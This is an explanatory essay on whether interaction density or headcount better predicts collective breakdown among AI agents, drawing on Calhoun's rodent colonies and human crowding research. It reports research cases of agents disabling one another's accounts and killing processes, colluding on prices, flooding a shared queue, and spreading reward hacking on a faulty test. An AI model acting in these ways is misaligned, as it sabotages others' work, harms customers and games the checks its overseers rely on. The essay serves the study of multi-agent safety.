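# Interaction density versus headcount as a cause of collective breakdown among AI agents

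## What the claim says and how its terms are defined

Collective breakdown among AI agents is a failure of a group of language-model programs that its members would not show alone. Agents in a group may undo one another's work, flood a computer that all of them need, or take up a teammate's cheating. Companies are putting more and more agents to work on shared code and in shared markets, so it matters what makes such groups fail. The obvious suspect is size. A rival hypothesis puts the cause elsewhere:

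The number of interactions each agent has predicts collective breakdown better than the number of agents. A thousand agents that each deal with four others should therefore be less prone to breakdown than fifty agents that do the same kind of work and all deal with one another.

The idea comes from research on animals. In 1962 the ecologist John B. Calhoun described crowded rat colonies that had collapsed into violence and withdrawal. The popular lesson was that too many animals in too little room destroy a society, but later researchers recognised that Calhoun's research concerned "degrees of social interaction" and not simply the number of individuals per unit of area, according to *The urban animal* (Ramsden, 2009), a short history of the work and its reception.

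### Agents and the ways they interact

An agent is a running instance of a language model that takes actions over many steps, using tools, a memory and often messages to other agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark comparison of single agents and teams, divides an agent into four parts: the model that reasons, the tool calls available to it, its internal memory, and a rule that turns the history of its actions and their results into the next action. After each action, the environment returns a result, which the agent adds to its history before acting again. Ten instances of one model count as ten agents because each acts on its own history.

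Direct messages are the most visible way for one agent to affect another. The text enters the recipient's history and so affects what it does next. Agents also affect one another by reading and changing shared files. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs of AI coding agents, most of them in teams. They logged messages, file writes and file reads as separate kinds of event because files work differently from messages. A direct message reaches one recipient, but any number of agents can read a file, in any order and after any delay, even once its author has stopped work. Two agents can therefore interact through a file without ever messaging each other.

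The remaining route is competition for a shared resource, meaning anything that several agents use or change, such as a server, a code repository or a job queue. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means to coordinate. They set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A count of messages would show no interaction among these agents, even though each agent's requests hindered the others'.

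Agents that lose one channel may interact through another instead. In a pricing game, also run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

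### Headcount, interaction density and physical density

Headcount, written N, is the number of agents, animals or people in a group. Interaction density is the number of interactions an average member has per unit of time or, for agents, per turn of reasoning. Physical density is the number of members per unit of floor area or volume.

*Stress Varies Along the Social Density Continuum*, by the neuroscientists Love and Zelikowsky (2020), gives the clearest worked example of interaction density. Four mice share a cage and each meets the other three every day. The paper counts a meeting once for each participant, so that makes 12 encounters a day, or 3.0 per mouse. With eight mice in the cage, the total is 56 encounters, or 7.0 per mouse. In a larger and more complex enclosure, where not every animal meets every other, ten animals might have 70 encounters between them, which is again 7.0 each.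 The two groups differ in headcount but have the same interaction density. Floor area affects interaction density only by changing which animals meet. Love and Zelikowsky also expect harm from both isolation and crowding, so on their account the safest amount of contact lies somewhere in the middle.

Their measure counts unique encounters and leaves out repeats. It equals the average degree of the contact network, the map of who can interact with whom. An agent's degree, written k, is its number of partners on that map, so an agent that sends a hundred messages to a single partner has a degree of one. Kim and colleagues instead measure message density, the number of messages between agents per reasoning turn. This captures the volume of traffic but not how many partners share it, and it leaves out files and queues. The number of partners can rise while traffic falls. On one of Destefanis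 and Aste's tasks, the number of messages sent from any one agent to any other fell from about three in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight, even though agents in the larger teams had more partners. Anyone making a claim about interaction density therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

Love and Zelikowsky's term for their quantity, "social density", can also mislead, because crowding researchers of the 1970s used it for something nearly opposite. Dargahi (1978) explains in *Subjective experience of social/spatial density in experimental and natural settings* that experimenters varied social density by putting groups of different sizes into the same amount of space, and spatial density by putting groups of the same size into rooms of different sizes. The psychologists Garvin McCain, Verne Cox and Paul Paulus followed that usage in the National Institute of Justice's *The Effect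 of Prison Crowding on Inmate Behavior* (1980), where social density is the number of occupants in a living unit and spatial density is the square feet available to each.

Social density in the older sense is therefore headcount in a fixed space. McCain, Cox and Paulus found that it usually affected prisoners more than floor space did. Their result compares numbers with space, so it doesn't show whether a fuller dormitory is worse because it holds more people or because each man in it has more people to deal with. A reader who took "social density" in its newer sense would mistake the result for direct proof that contact does the harm. It is safer to call the quantity in the hypothesis "interaction density" and keep "social density" for the studies that used it in the older sense.

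*On the distinction between density and crowding* (Stokols, 1972) reserves "density" for the purely spatial condition and "crowding" for the motivational state people experience when limited space combines with social and personal circumstances. The hypothesis about agents concerns only whether a count of interactions predicts a count of failures, so it does not require agents to experience anything.

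### Why headcount and interaction density are easy to confuse

In a group where everyone deals with everyone, each of the N agents has N − 1 partners. The product N(N − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Going from ten agents to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950 and each agent's number of partners from 9 to 99. Because an agent's number of partners, its degree, is always the headcount less one, no amount of data from such groups could show which of the two causes a breakdown.

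Now suppose each agent has a fixed number of partners, k, however large the group. A group of N agents then has Nk/2 pairs. With four partners each, ten agents form 20 pairs and a hundred agents form 200. The total grows in proportion to the group's size, while the load on each agent stays at four partners.

| Arrangement | Pairs, 10 agents | Pairs, 100 agents | Partners per agent, from 10 agents to 100 |
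|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone deals with everyone | 45 | 4,950 | 9 to 99 |
| Each agent deals with four others | 20 | 200 | 4 to 4 |
| All deal only with one coordinator | 9 | 99 | coordinator 9 to 99, the rest 1 to 1 |

The last row shows the arrangement that Kim and colleagues call centralized. Its average degree stays just under two at any size, but the coordinator's load grows as fast as any agent's in the all-to-all group. If the coordinator fails under that load, the average degree would not have predicted it.

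Teams left to organise themselves can end up near either extreme of interaction density. Destefanis and Aste gave some teams a specification cut into fragments, which the agents had to reassemble. In teams of eight, the average agent maintained 5.47 message partners out of a possible 7. Other teams built a processing chain in which each agent owned one or more consecutive steps and mainly needed to agree on formats with its neighbours. In teams of sixteen working on this task, the average agent maintained 0.28 partners out of a possible 15.

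Even there, whether interaction density rises or falls with headcount depends on whether one counts messages sent or received. On the same sixteen-step chain, teams of eight and sixteen agents sent almost the same total number of messages per run (47.0 and 46.8), so the number each agent sent fell by half, from about six to about three. But the larger teams had largely switched to broadcasts, which are messages addressed to the whole team, and these rose from 12.3 to 34.0 per run. Since each broadcast in a sixteen-agent team goes to fifteen other members, the number of messages the average agent received roughly doubled, from about 15 to about 33.

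Few studies vary both interaction density and headcount. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of web-development agents, notes that earlier work has mostly examined either communication or population size and has done little systematic analysis of the two together. When a study finds that larger teams perform worse, the cause could therefore usually be either headcount or interaction density.

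### Signs of collective breakdown

Researchers have measured breakdown in several ways. The simplest is the rate of failed tasks. Kim and colleagues divide a team's error rate by that of a single agent on the same work, so a ratio above one means that working together has added errors. This fits the definition of breakdown well because it compares the team with a single agent. In shared code, breakdown shows up as abandoned changes. Programmers submit a change as a "pull request", which someone must merge into the main version before it takes effect, and Anthropic tracks the fraction of agents' pull requests that are ever merged. For flooded resources, one can compare the number of requests made with the number served, as in the job queue.

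Conflict is harder to measure on a scale. Anthropic told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language, and told none of them about the others. The agents disabled one another's accounts and killed one another's processes, and the researchers recorded whether each episode ended by force, by all but one agent giving up, by truce, or not at all. When cheating spreads, a rising share of agents break a rule after contact with others that have broken it. When agents converge on a bad choice, a large share of them take the same harmful option. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but are tempted to betray one another, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their overall rewards.

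These outcomes are different, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same cause. The fight over the program involved only three agents, and it began with instructions that could not all be carried out. Convergence may require no contact between agents. In one of Anthropic's trials, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time, and 18 gave a new branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes such convergence to a shared model and similar circumstances. If that is right, cutting the links between agents would do little to prevent it, and each additional copy of the model would add to the number making the same mistake.

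Comparing lone agents with teams can lead researchers to attribute cheating to headcount or interaction when neither caused it. In Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents faced programming problems in which one test was faulty, and the instructions forbade writing code to pass it. Working alone, 7% of agents broke this rule. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of their members' work, 33% broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. A further experiment traced the gap to a line in the team instructions that told agents their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same line and an empty record to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, so neither headcount nor interaction accounts for the first-round gap.

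The cause matters because the two candidates call for different safeguards. An operator who blames headcount will limit how many instances may run at once. That limit is easy to enforce, but it loses the work that additional agents would have done, and it would not have stopped three agents from fighting over one program. An operator who blames interaction density will instead limit contact by giving each agent fewer partners, keeping agents out of one another's files, or restricting how often each may call on a queue. The group can then keep growing, but if headcount was the real cause, that growth will lead to the failure the operator meant to prevent.

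Limiting contact also has drawbacks. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents that searched assigned sections of the code in isolation. The connected agents built themselves tools and learned to specialise. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the connected agents found 266 flaws and the isolated agents found 21, though the connected agents used about four times as much computation, measured in text generated, and could search code that the isolated agents had not been assigned. Within the code that both groups covered, they used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so an operator who had forbidden contact would have missed most of what the connected agents found.

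## Calhoun's rats and mice

The popular story of Calhoun's work combines three experiments that ended differently. A population of wild rats in a Maryland field stopped growing at about 150 adults. Domesticated rats in indoor pens lost most of their infants, while Calhoun held the number of adults steady. Only the mice in the last experiment, Universe 25, died out.

| Experiment | Floor area | Animals | Floor per animal | Outcome |
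|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towson enclosure, from 1947 | about 1,000 m² | 150 adult rats | about 7 m² | growth stopped |
| Indoor pens, reported in 1962 | about 13 m² | 80 adult rats | about 0.16 m² | 80 to 96% of infants died in the worst-affected groups |
| Universe 25, from 1968 | about 6.6 m² | 2,200 mice at the peak | about 0.003 m² | births ceased and the colony died out |

### Towson: growth stops with room to spare

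Calhoun's work on crowding began with pest control. In the 1940s a project at Johns Hopkins University poisoned rats in Baltimore's blocks of row houses, and each block's population later climbed back to roughly its old level and leveled off. Calhoun writes in *The Ecology and Sociology of the Norway Rat* (1963) that many blocks held steady despite plenty of food in open bins and good burrowing ground that lay unused. In one trial he released rats from distant blocks into a settled population, adding about 65% to its number. Deaths rose in both groups, and the newcomers died at about three times the residents' rate. Calhoun took this as a sign that disrupted social relationships raise mortality. But because the trial introduced strangers and increased the headcount at the same time, it could not separate the two effects.

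Calhoun hypothesized that social interaction would halt a population's growth even with no predators and ample food and shelter. To test this, he fenced a quarter of an acre at Towson, Maryland, and put in five pairs of wild rats. Only one of the females bred successfully. All the regular food and water was in a central enclosure, where 10 to 15 rats could eat at once. The 36 nest boxes were in four corner areas behind an inner fence. After 27 months the population had levelled off at 150 adults.

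Accounts of Towson usually compare that number, 150, with 5,000. In *Escaping the Laboratory* (2008), a history of the experiments, Ramsden and Adams give 5,000 as the number that Calhoun calculated the enclosure could hold. Calhoun's own *Population Density and Social Pathology*, a 1962 article reprinted in 1970, instead gives it as the number of adults that the observed rate of reproduction should have produced, given how few adults died. The gap between 150 and 5,000 therefore mostly reflects infant deaths. Calhoun blamed these on stress from social interaction, which he thought had disrupted the mothers' care of their young.

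Lack of floor space probably didn't cause the infant deaths. Each adult at Towson had about 7 square metres, slightly more than the entire floor on which 2,200 mice later lived in Universe 25. Contact between rats is a more likely cause, because every rat had to visit the same small enclosure to eat. But Calhoun had no second colony with fewer rats, or with food in several places, for comparison. Inbreeding could also have killed infants, because Calhoun had trapped the founders on an isolated island to get genetically similar animals, and the whole colony then descended from a single mother.

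### The behavioural sink

For his next experiments, Calhoun moved indoors and used domesticated albino rats. The room measured ten feet by fourteen, and electrified barriers divided it into four pens joined by narrow ramps. According to an article in the magazine *Cabinet* (2011), the room could support at most 48 rats. That is twelve to a pen. Calhoun let each of six populations grow to 80 adults, or 20 to a pen if spread evenly, and then removed surviving young to keep the number there.

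The rats spread unevenly, and the first reason was the layout. The ramps joined the pens in a row, so each end pen had one entrance and each middle pen had two. In an end pen, a dominant male could guard the single ramp, keep other males out and live with a group of females. No male could guard both entrances to a middle pen, and the excluded rats collected there. Calhoun describes groups of six or seven females with one male, and others of 20 males with 10 females.

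Feeding then made the imbalance worse. Every pen had its own food hopper, but a rat eating in a middle pen was more likely to have company because more rats lived there. In the first three populations the food was hard pellets behind wire mesh, which took a long time to eat, so meals often overlapped. The rats came to associate eating with company and began to pass by quiet hoppers in favour of a busy one. Each new arrival made the busy hopper more attractive to the next. In what Calhoun called the behavioural sink, as many as 60 of the 80 rats eventually gathered in one pen at feeding times, and individuals rarely ate alone.

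The gathering disrupted sequences of behavior that had to run without interruption, such as courtship, nest-building and nursing, though it did not starve the rats. Many females could not carry a pregnancy to term or did not survive giving birth. Others failed to care for their litters. Some males became frantically overactive, some mounted inappropriate partners and some turned to cannibalism. Others withdrew, coming out to eat and drink only while the rest slept.

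In the other three populations Calhoun supplied powdered food in open hoppers. The rats ate it quickly, so fewer meals overlapped, and no sink formed. The difference in feeding created an accidental comparison between colonies with the same number of adults and the same floor space. Infant mortality in the worst-affected groups reached 96% where the sink formed and 80% where it did not.

If 80 rats are spread evenly over four pens, each rat shares its pen with 19 others. If 60 are in one pen and the remaining 20 are scattered over the other three, the average rat shares its pen with about 46. Because the headcount is the same in both cases, the comparison favours contact over headcount as an explanation of the extra deaths. But it cannot separate contact from local crowding, since 60 rats in one pen also have far less floor space each. It also leaves most of the deaths unexplained, since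 80% of infants died even without a sink. All six populations were equally large, and Calhoun had no uncrowded colony to show how many infants would have died anyway.

Calhoun later found that the diet had probably contributed. In the lecture *From Mice to Men*, Calhoun (1973) reports that the feed in his earlier crowding studies had contained four times the normal level of vitamin A. He repeated the work with two synthetic diets that differed only in vitamin A. Under severe crowding, 53.8% of the young survived to weaning on the normal diet and 24.2% on the high-vitamin diet. When the experimenters disturbed a nest within about two days of a birth, the figures were 49.5% and 7.5%.

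A survival rate of 24.2% means that about 76% died, close to the 80% in the pens without a sink. The two figures describe different groups, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, a normal diet cut deaths to 46% in rats that were also severely crowded, so the feed may have caused a good part of the mortality that made the 1962 article famous.

### Universe 25

In 1968 Calhoun put four pairs of mice into a square pen 2.57 metres on a side, with food for about 9,500 animals, water for 6,150 and nesting room for 3,840. The first litter arrived only on day 104, after what Calhoun called "initial turmoil", according to *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (Gwizdałła and Duś, 2026), which tries to reproduce the colony's history by computer. The population doubled about every 55 days until day 315, when there were 620 mice, 150 of them adults. After that, doubling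 took about 145 days. The population peaked near 2,200 around day 560, about when the last surviving young were born. By 22 June 1972 only 122 mice remained, as Melchor reports in *Universe 25 Experiment* (2022), and they later died of old age.

Calhoun explained the collapse as a chain of events that began with good living conditions. Few mice died young, so many more reached adolescence than the established groups had room for. Territorial males had to turn away so many that their defence weakened to mild threats. Nursing females took over the fighting, and their aggression spread to their own pups. Some mothers maimed or killed their pups, and others drove them out several days before weaning. These young mice left home without having formed a strong bond with any adult. When they tried to approach one another, another mouse usually interrupted by passing between them.

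Most of the last generation therefore never learned how to deal with other mice. Calhoun called the sleek, unscarred animals among them the "beautiful ones". They ate, drank, slept and groomed, but did not fight or mate. "They never learned to court, so there was no mating," he explains in a film that the National Library of Medicine presents in *John B. Calhoun Film 7.1* (2017).

In this account, contact harms the mice in two ways. Territorial males suffer from direct encounters, and because these males are a minority, an average over the whole colony would understate how many they face. Young mice suffer because bystanders interrupt encounters they need, so more completed interactions would have helped them.

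The decline is harder to explain by headcount or the amount of contact at the time. Headcount and physical density both fell as the old mice died, and the survivors could easily have avoided one another, but breeding did not resume. If Calhoun was right about the cause, the conditions in which the mice grew up mattered more than those they were living in when the colony failed.

Universe 25 was also the only colony of its kind. Calhoun had ended his previous crowding experiments early for lack of laboratory space, Melchor writes, so nobody knows how they would have turned out, and he did not run a matched colony at a lower density. Chance may have strongly affected the outcome. Gwizdałła and Duś simulated individual mice with set probabilities of mating, litter size and death, and ran each combination of settings 100 times. During the growth phase alone, results for a single combination varied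 by several tens of percent around their average, and some simulated colonies died out. Of thousands of runs, only a few dozen came within 20 animals of Calhoun's figures for day 315. Gwizdałła and Duś concluded that his record has to be treated as one particular run.

### Replications and rival causes

*Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*, a sceptical review of the experiments, finds only two partial replications by other researchers, and neither colony collapsed. In 1966 a doctoral student named Kessler founded two dense populations with mice from four strains. They reached a density of less than 20 square centimetres of floor per mouse, compared with about 30 square centimetres in Universe 25 at its peak. Pregnancies became rare and many infants died, but the populations settled at a stable size and the adults stayed healthy. Mice that Kessler moved to less crowded quarters bred again. In 1971 another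 researcher, Hammock, used a different strain. The main colony levelled off at a low density, with high infant mortality but none of the other disorders Calhoun reported. When Hammock removed animals, the colony grew back.

If lack of floor space alone could destroy a colony, Kessler's mice should have collapsed before Calhoun's. Calhoun attributed the stability of Kessler's mice to the social effects of starting with more founders. The review presents a genetic explanation as more likely, since Kessler's 16 pairs from four strains had much more genetic variety than Calhoun's four pairs, which were probably inbred. Harmful mutations could have built up in Universe 25 until the mice could no longer reproduce, though according to the review it is doubtful that the experiment ran for enough generations. An infection that causes sterility would also spread faster in a dense colony, and audience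 members asked about poor sanitation when Calhoun presented his results.

A fostering experiment could have distinguished between these causes. If an infection was responsible, moving a few survivors into a healthy colony should have harmed that colony. If the fault was genetic, the survivors' pups should have grown up abnormal even with healthy foster families, while pups damaged only by their upbringing should have recovered. Calhoun came closest to such a test when he spared eight of the healthiest rats from one of the populations in the 1962 article. With the rest of the colony gone, they had fewer litters than normal, and none of their young survived. The review presents this as evidence of a genetic fault, because the rats were no longer crowded. But the result fits Calhoun's view equally well, because the eight had grown up in the crowd.

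*Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (Mantzaris, 2025) proposes that a fixed, visible hierarchy caused the collapse, rather than headcount or contact. In this account, the open pen let every animal see the whole pecking order. Contests, courtship and parental care are worth the effort while an animal does not know where it will rank, but once its rank is fixed and visible, it has nothing to gain from them and withdraws.

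The model represents this as a game that pairs of animals play every month. Each animal either engages or withdraws, and its payoff depends on u, the uncertainty about rank. u runs from 1 (completely unknown) to 0 (certain). Two animals that both engage get 3 + 2u each, and two that both withdraw get 1 each. If only one engages, it gets 2.5u and the other gets 5 − 0.5u. When u is 1, engaging gives the higher payoff whether the other animal engages (5 against 4.5) or withdraws (2.5 against 1). When u is 0, withdrawing gives the higher payoff whether the other engages (5 against 3) or withdraws (1 against 0). Births depend on the square of the share of animals that engage, because both parents have to engage. By the paper's formula, 87.5% of animals engage when u is 0.75, and none do once u has fallen to 0.4.

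The simulated population rises to about 2,200 and then disappears, as the real one did, but much of that curve is built into the assumptions. The value of u follows a timetable taken from Universe 25. It stays at 1 until month 10.5, falls to 0.75 by month 18.5 and then approaches zero. It does not depend on how many animals there are, how often they meet or how much of the pen they can see. The simulation has no variable for visibility, so it cannot show that visibility had any effect.

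Mantzaris also changes the birth and survival rates at the same dates. During the growth phase, the settings produce an increase of 55% a month. Once the plateau begins, they allow at most 11%, even if every animal still engages, so most of the slowdown has nothing to do with rank. The end of births follows from the game, once the timetable has lowered u. But even without births, roughly 200 animals would still have been alive at month 52 if monthly survival had stayed at its initial 93%. The simulated colony dies out by then because the model also lowers survival, step by step, to 57% a month.

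### Contact frequency and the group of twelve

Ramsden and Adams summarise Calhoun's theory of why crowding does harm, drawing on papers he published between 1963 and 1971. He held that an animal can cope with only so many meaningful interactions before it comes under stress. That limit sets a maximum group size, which Calhoun put at twelve for both rats and people. As numbers rise, an animal loses control over how often it meets others. The unwanted meetings lead to hostility or withdrawal, and eventually to the disorders he saw in the pens.

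Ramsden's view that this research concerned degrees of social interaction is therefore fair to Calhoun. Calhoun completed the text of the Towson book in 1956, six years before the famous article. In it, he gave the study's central aim as finding out how far social interactions influence population growth, and he included a section on how group structure changes the frequency of contact between rats. Even in the 1962 article, which often refers to population density, he attributed the deaths at Towson to "stress from social interaction". Later writers who made the same point against the popular version were restoring Calhoun's own argument.

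Calhoun did encourage the popular version, though. In the same article he writes of behaviour "induced by population density", and in the 1973 lecture he calls the cause "overcrowding". When he presented Universe 25, audience members asked whether overcrowding itself was to blame. Gwizdałła and Duś report that he compared the pen with Hong Kong and pointed to abnormal behaviour that high density could not entirely explain.

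Calhoun contrasted interaction with space, but the hypothesis about AI agents depends on a contrast between interaction and headcount, which his theory does not supply. His figure of twelve is itself a headcount, and it can serve as a limit on contact only if each member of a group deals with all the others.

Some of Calhoun's later work begins to separate the effects of density and contact. In certain colonies he added rooms, which let the animals live at high density without being forced into unwanted contact. According to Melchor, this largely prevented the social damage. This is the most direct support for the contact hypothesis in Calhoun's own research, although the extra rooms may also have added floor space.

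Calhoun's measurements of activity show another way that contact can fall as headcount rises. He recorded how often each rat was active in the parts of the pen where most social encounters took place, and called this its "social velocity". The average fell as groups grew. Suppose each rat in a group of N spends a fraction v of its time in the shared area, independently of the others. Two rats must be there together to meet, so a rat's exposure to others is proportional to v²(N − 1). With 40 rats that each spend half their time there, this equals 9.75. With 80 rats that each spend a quarter of their time there, it is about 4.9, so doubling the headcount has come with about half the contact per rat.

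Kessler's crowded mice seem to have behaved in this way. Kessler reported that social interaction declined in the dense populations, and took this as evidence against theories that crowding does harm by increasing interaction. Calhoun could have answered that too much contact causes withdrawal. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both a rise and a fall in contact would support it. A test would have to measure contact before the animals begin to withdraw and check whether the colonies with the most contact are the ones that later fail.

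## Crowding studies on people and monkeys

Calhoun's colonies grew in pens of fixed size, so each surviving pup added a neighbour and left less floor space for the others. Researchers studying people could vary the number of neighbours and the floor space separately.

### Experiments with room size

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought that crowding would make population growth real to city dwellers, encouraged a young psychologist, Jonathan Freedman, to study it in the laboratory. At Stanford and later at Columbia, Freedman gave tasks to equal-sized groups of high-school and university students in rooms of different sizes. He wanted to know how much density caused stress, discomfort, aggression and competitiveness, as Ramsden explains in *From Rodent Utopia to Urban Hell*, a paper on psychologists' attempts to find in people the disorders Calhoun saw in rodents. In his 1975 book *Crowding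 and Behavior*, Freedman reported that density had no appreciable harmful effect.

Because the group stayed the same size, a student in the small room had as many people to deal with as a student in the large one. The result counts against physical density as a cause of harm, but the experiment did not test headcount or interaction density. The psychologist Andrew Baum also objected that Calhoun's rats had lived in crowded conditions for long periods, which Freedman's students had not.

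Stokols had already explained in 1972 why such experiments might find little effect. He argued that density is necessary for people to feel crowded but not sufficient, unless a room is so packed that heat and stuffiness alone cause distress. Limited space starts to bother people when they have to coordinate their movements or compete with one another. Friends busy with separate tasks may hardly notice a small room. Freedman had varied room size but none of these social conditions, and Stokols proposed that experimenters vary them independently of space.

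One laboratory experiment did vary both the number of people and the size of the room. In *The effects of social and spatial density upon attraction, crowding, task performance*, men in small or large groups held discussions, solved anagrams and sat on a mock jury in a small or a large room. They felt more crowded in the small room but reported more negative emotions in the large one. They liked one another less in the larger groups. But everyone in a discussion deals with everyone else, so each man in a larger group also had more people to interact with.

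### Dormitories and homes

A longer test compared two kinds of dormitory at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. In the corridor design, 34 students shared a bathroom and a lounge, compared with only 4 or 6 in the suite design, but space per student was similar. Valins and Baum (1973), in *Residential Group Size, Social Interaction, and Crowding*, concluded that the corridor design forced residents to interact with too many people, often at inconvenient times or with people they disliked. These residents experienced stress and developed habits that might reduce it. According to de Waal, Aureli and Judge (2000), in *Coping with Crowding*, Baum and his co-workers later found that students who shared facilities with many others spent less time socialising and more often kept their doors closed.

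This is good evidence that floor space was not the cause, but whether it is also evidence against headcount depends on which group one counts. A building of 204 students could have six corridors of 34 or 34 suites of six. Its headcount is the same either way, but each student shares facilities with 33 others in a corridor and with five in a suite. If the group is the whole building, the dormitories support the contact hypothesis, because dividing a large population into small units reduced the stress. If the group is the people who share a bathroom, headcount and the number of potential partners rise together, and the comparison cannot separate them.

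Sharing a bathroom also determines only how many people a student is likely to run into. A student who stays behind a closed door may have fewer encounters than one in a friendly suite. The same problem applies to Calhoun's crowded animals, because some of them withdrew too.

A survey of 58 university students in a trailer park directly compared occupancy with social interaction. The number of occupants accounted for more of the variation in the students' answers about their homes than social interactions did, which goes against the hypothesis. However, the trailers were identical, so each extra occupant also reduced the space available to the others, and the survey cannot show that headcount itself was responsible.

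The best-known comparison of whole neighbourhoods comes from Chicago. In 1972 the sociologists Omer Galle, Walter Gove and J. Miller McPherson compared the number of people per acre with the number per room. A district of tall apartment blocks can have many people per acre but few per room. After allowing for social class and ethnicity, the researchers found that problems such as high mortality and juvenile delinquency were more closely associated with people per room than with people per acre. This fits an explanation based on contact, because people can avoid most of their neighbours but not the relatives they share a room with. However, more people per room also means less space per person, and the researchers did not count encounters.

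### Prisons

McCain, Cox and Paulus compared more kinds of housing in their National Institute of Justice study. They collected data on about 1,400 inmates in six federal prisons, where inmates had to stay in their living quarters only during sleeping hours. The inmates rated their housing on a four-point scale from "uncrowded" to "very crowded", and the researchers took the number of illness complaints from infirmary records.

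| Housing | Occupants per unit | Square feet per person | Average crowding rating (higher is more crowded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, single cell | 1 | 54 | 1.4 |
| Atlanta, three-man cell | 3 | 59 | 2.4 |
| Atlanta, four-man cell | 4 | 44 | 2.1 |
| Atlanta, five-man cell | 5 | 35 | 3.1 |
| Atlanta, six-man cell | 6 | 29 | 3.3 |
| Danbury, single cell | 1 | 48 or 60 | 1.5 |
| Danbury, cubicle | 1 | 50 | 1.5 |
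| Danbury, open dormitory | 54 or 65 | 49 or 59 | 3.2 |

The clearest comparison is between Atlanta's one-man and three-man cells. Men in the three-man cells had slightly more floor space each, yet they felt more crowded and complained of crowding more than twice as often. In the cells for four to six men, space per man shrank as the number of men grew, so the rest of the Atlanta series cannot separate the effect of space from the effect of number.

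Across all the prisons, the rate of illness complaints rose with the number of occupants (a correlation of 0.38) but had no significant relation to space per person (−0.19). Feeling crowded was related to both, slightly more strongly to space (−0.59) than to occupants (0.45). McCain, Cox and Paulus had also studied a state prison where men spent much of the day in their cells, and space had the stronger effect there. Their general finding that the number of occupants matters more than space therefore applies best to illness complaints and to people who can leave their quarters during the day.

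Comparing fuller units with emptier ones still cannot separate the effect of headcount from that of contact, but partitions come closer. The cubicles at Danbury had walls five and a half feet high, which made it easier for the men in a dormitory to keep to themselves without reducing the number of men there. The table lists each cubicle as a one-person unit, as McCain, Cox and Paulus did, although its occupant slept in a room full of other men. Men in cubicles felt no more crowded than men in single cells. They could still hear their neighbours, and noise was their most common complaint, but few complained of crowding.

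The illness records at Danbury did not show the same benefit. After the first six weeks in their housing, men in cubicles made 0.183 complaints a week, compared with 0.165 in open dormitories and 0.081 in single cells. The researchers suspected that a recent change in the cubicle unit's programme had left the men anxious about where they would go next. At the other two prisons with both cubicles and open dormitories, illness rates were lower in the cubicles.

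At Texarkana, removing about ten men from a 40-man dormitory did not improve the inmates' ratings. Inmates gave better ratings to a 50-man dormitory divided into three bays than to open dormitories with 30 or 40 men. If headcount decided the ratings, the 50-man dormitory should have done worst. But it also had more space and many single bunks, either of which could have improved its ratings.

By contrast, records from the Texas prison system suggest that headcount matters. Prisons with an average of about 1,600 inmates had a suicide rate roughly ten times that of prisons with about 800. Among inmates aged 17 to 45, the death rate from causes other than suicide, violence and accidents was 2.8 times as high. Most inmates in both groups of prisons lived in two-man cells of the same size, so the number of cellmates cannot easily explain the gap. McCain, Cox and Paulus found no factor other than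 total population that seemed to account for it.

This is the best evidence for headcount in the human studies, but it is weaker than the ratios suggest. Suicides are rare, so a tenfold difference may reflect only a few deaths. The researchers did not measure how many people an inmate met in the yard, the dining hall or at work, and that number may also be higher in a large prison. They also found no systematic relation between the size of an institution and inmates' reactions in the six federal prisons they visited.

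A more general objection is that different prisoners end up in different housing. *Prison Crowding Research Reexamined*, a critical review, concludes that this selection probably explains the link between dormitories and illness complaints. It also points out that prisoners report illness for psychological and social reasons as well as medical ones. At some prisons, inmates earned better housing through seniority, so men in single cells had often been at the prison longer. To address this, McCain, Cox and Paulus compared men with similar lengths of stay, and at Danbury the complaint rate in dormitories was still twice that in single cells. But men with equal stays can differ in other ways that affect both their housing and their infirmary visits. The crowding ratings are less open to this objection than the illness figures, because the differences in ratings were large and appeared at every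 security level.

### Overload, control and interference

Researchers have proposed three main ways other people's presence could do harm. The first is overload, in which every encounter takes some attention and a person who has too many starts to miss things, grow tense or withdraw. Valins and Baum used overload to explain their findings in corridor dormitories. The prison data supported this idea less, because inmates in crowded housing did not report taking part in fewer social or educational activities.

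The second explanation is loss of control. On this view, people can tolerate many encounters if they can choose when to start and end them. *The perception of crowding*, a review and experiment, lists control over one's activities and over ending a situation among the things that make people feel less crowded. A closed door or a cubicle wall gives a resident some of this control. In the prisons, however, McCain, Cox and Paulus found no significant overall relation between density and inmates' answers to questions about choice and control, although the answers differed between some types of housing. They favoured a related explanation, that partitions help because they give each man his own territory.

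The third is interference, in which others get in the way of what an individual is trying to do, as when mice in Universe 25 passed between two young animals that were approaching each other. Stokols made interference central to his theory. Interference explains why the same number of people can be harmless in one activity and frustrating in another. Thirty people can read in a library and barely affect one another, but they would get in each other's way if they were cooking in one kitchen.

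These explanations differ in which interactions matter. If overload is the cause, all of them do, including the pleasant ones. If loss of control is the cause, only unwanted interactions matter, and if interference is the cause, only interactions that disrupt an activity do. Interaction density as a plain count fits overload best. A student with twenty chosen visitors a day has the same interaction density as one with twenty unwelcome visitors, but they should suffer equally only if overload is the cause.

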